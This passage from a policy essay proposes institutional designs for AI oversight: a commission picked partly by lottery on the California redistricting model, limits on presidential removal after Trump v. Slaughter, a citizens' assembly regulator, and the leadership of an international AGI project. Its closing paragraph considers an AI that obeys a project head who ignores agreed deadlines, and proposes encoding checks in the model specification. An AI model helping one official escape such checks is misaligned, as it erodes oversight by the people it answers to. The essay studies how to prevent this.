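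The strikes let each party remove the applicants it fears most, and the draw stops a party from planning who will serve. Together they limit infiltration but don't prevent it. If a party sneaked three loyalists into the 12 names left in one group, there would be a 62% chance that the draw picked at least one of them, but less than a 0.5% chance that it picked all three.

The commission has a fairly good record. Courts rejected challenges to its 2011 maps, voters upheld its state senate map in a 2012 referendum, and all 14 members approved the new maps in 2021. But politicians have found ways to influence the maps without controlling the commission. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2011 that Democrats had secretly organised groups to testify as ordinary residents, which the party disputed. In November 2025, voters approved a plan from the state's Democratic leaders to replace the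 commission's congressional map until 2030, in response to Republicans redrawing districts in Texas.

### An AI commission on the same pattern

An AI commission needs more technical knowledge than a redistricting commission. It also handles secrets, and it has to keep working, whereas a redistricting commission can disband once its map is finished. It might have nine members: three with technical experience in AI or computer security, three with experience in law, auditing or regulation, and three from the general public. Each member would serve a single six-year term, and one seat in each group would fall vacant every two years. To stagger the terms, the first members in each group would draw lots for terms of two, four or six years.

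Applications would be open, but people who recently worked in party politics or in the head of government's office would be ineligible, as in California. A ten-year ban on former AI company staff would probably leave too few experts, so these applicants could instead be required to have been away from the companies for two years and to sell all their shares in them. Members would also be barred from working in the industry for two years after leaving the oversight body, and would receive full pay during that time.

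Three auditors chosen by lot would work with technical advisers to shortlist 15 people for each group. The leaders of the government and of the opposition could each strike two people from every group, but AI companies could not strike anyone. A public draw would then pick two of the remaining 11 in each group, and the six people drawn would choose the other three members. Each time three seats later became vacant, a draw would fill two and the remaining members would fill the third.

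The draw could still seat members who favor the industry. Suppose four of the 11 technical candidates would side with the companies. The chance of drawing two of them is 11%, and they would still have only two of the nine votes. The larger risk is that other members would defer to them on technical questions. The commission would therefore need its own testing staff, and members from the other groups should be able to question that staff directly. If each of the nine members had an independent 20% chance of being unfit, a majority would be unfit only about 2% of the time.

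The commission could require more votes for decisions that are harder to undo. Pausing a model for a few days might take three votes, requiring a safety measure five, and allowing a company to publish the weights of a dangerous model seven. The commission would hire a chief inspector to run its daily work, and five members could dismiss the inspector at any time.

Security clearance could give the government a hidden veto over who serves, because the executive decides who gets clearance. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, after he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The US government voided that decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair. To reduce this risk, investigators could vet everyone on the shortlist before any names are struck from it, give written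 reasons for refusing anyone, and defend those reasons before judges with clearance. In the United States, Congress would have to provide for this explicitly, since courts normally leave clearance decisions to the executive. Members without clearance could still vote on everything that isn't secret.

California's record only modestly supports this design. Drawing districts uses public data, and few people would gain billions from the result. Screening errors would also matter more in AI oversight, since an honest shortlist depends on auditors recognising character, which no existing test does well. A national government could also pass a law that takes the most important decisions away from the commission, as California's politicians did.

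### What a president can undo

American commissions have traditionally relied on staggered terms and protection from dismissal to keep presidents from controlling them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, has five members with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has a similar party limit but shorter terms. The length of the terms and the number of members determine how quickly a president can replace a majority by waiting:

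| Body | Members | Term | Terms ending in four years | Protection from dismissal in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve board | 7 | 14 years | 2 | Upheld by the Supreme Court |
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 years | About 3 | None |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 5 | 5 years | 4 | In its statute, but probably no longer valid |

Presidents no longer need to wait to replace members of most of these bodies. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by 6 to 3 that Congress can't limit the president to dismissing FTC members for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. The constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so anyone who uses part of that power must answer to the president, who must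 be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the Court counted all of these as executive power. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Lisa Cook, the governor Trump had tried to dismiss, kept her post while the case continued. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, called the majority's approach "a half-baked theory of executive power", as Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports. She asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should get an exception. A new AI commission would hardly have such a tradition, though its supporters might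 argue that controlling AI will matter as much as controlling money.

A federal commission that could block a model would almost certainly be using executive power, so the president could dismiss all its members. The president has to nominate such senior officials and the Senate has to confirm them, so they couldn't be appointed directly by lottery. A lottery could still produce a list of names for the president to consider, but the president could probably ignore it. Slaughter doesn't apply to state governments, so California could set up an AI commission under its own law, unless federal law overrode it.

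Slaughter left open whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a senior official, from being fired without cause. The director of the US center might be an inferior officer. But earlier cases allowed such protection mainly for officers with limited duties and no power over policy, so a director with real authority over AI companies would have a weaker claim to protection.

The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit presidential control. Congress could require a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for a commission to act, or a supermajority large enough to need a vote from the opposition party. The Senate could also refuse to confirm loyalists. But a commission with such rules may act slowly or not at all.

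Whether that matters depends on what happens when the commission does nothing. If companies can release a model unless the commission objects, a president who wants to help them can dismiss enough members to leave it without a quorum. If they need its approval first, emptying the commission stops new releases, so that president has a reason to keep it staffed. The second rule also gives the companies a reason to defend the commission, though they might prefer to lobby to abolish it.

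### A regulator made of citizens

The proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority, or AIRA, relies much more on sortition. It would be a non-profit organisation with a general assembly of randomly selected citizens from around the world, a governance committee as its executive, and an arbitration body to settle disputes. Assembly members would learn from experts and recommend rules for AI companies on matters such as privacy, security and fairness.

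AIRA mainly argues that citizens without political careers owe nothing to donors or parties. They would also serve shorter terms than ordinary legislators, so lobbyists would have less time to build relationships with them. AIRA's reply to the objection that randomly chosen members lack expertise is that a varied group can often make up for this by pooling what its members know. It also argues that having to justify decisions in public is a stronger form of accountability than elections.

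That last claim is doubtful, since a member who gives bad reasons still can't be voted out. AIRA also predicts that random selection would end lobbying and corruption, but lobbyists could still target the governance committee, which would run things between sessions. Since the assembly could only recommend rules, the rules would apply only to companies that agreed to follow them.

Citizens' assemblies are better suited to questions of value than to technical ones. A state could therefore let an assembly like AIRA's decide which risks are acceptable and have a commission modelled on California's enforce those limits, so that no single group of officials does both.

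### Who would head a government AI project

Governments may end up building advanced AI as well as overseeing it. Forethought argues that if the first AGI project might become a world government, it is better for a government to lead it than a company. Corporate governance was not designed or tested to handle political power, while democratic government is the best approach to political power that people have tried and has more legitimacy. Forethought also expects a government to take over a private project anyway, perhaps in haste and without allies. It claims only that the world-government scenario makes government leadership more desirable, and accepts that other considerations might outweigh this.

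The main objection to a government project is that it removes a check on power. A government can step in if a company becomes too powerful, as Forethought itself points out, but no one else in the country can do the same to the government. A government project also means that people who have won political contests choose its leader.

The nearest precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US Army put General Leslie Groves in charge in 1942. Groves picked Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos and overrode security officers who didn't want to clear him. This worked well for building a bomb quickly, but it let a few officials answering to one president fill every important post. With the same arrangement for AGI, the outcome would depend on the president's character. After Trump v. Slaughter, a president could probably also dismiss any head of an American project who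 refused an order.

Forethought would rather have a coalition of democracies run the project, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, roughly in proportion to its size. Fixing the shares would stop a country from gaining power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, and the countries would make a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, as happened with the satellite organisation Intelsat.

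Forethought doesn't say who would choose the project's head, and the voting rules would matter a lot. Suppose the United States had 40% of the votes. If appointing a head took two thirds, the United States could block any candidate but couldn't appoint one alone. If the head also needed two thirds every year to stay in office, the United States could end the appointment alone, so the head would have to keep its support. Renewal by simple majority would prevent that, but an ambitious head would then need fewer allies to stay.

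A deadline for renegotiation also depends on the AI's instructions. If the AI obeyed the project's head, the head could ignore the deadline, as many presidents have ignored the spirit of their term limits. The coalition would need to write the deadline and the rules for replacing the head into the model specification before training, and give its members separate access to check that the AI follows them. Changing those passages should require more votes than choosing the head.
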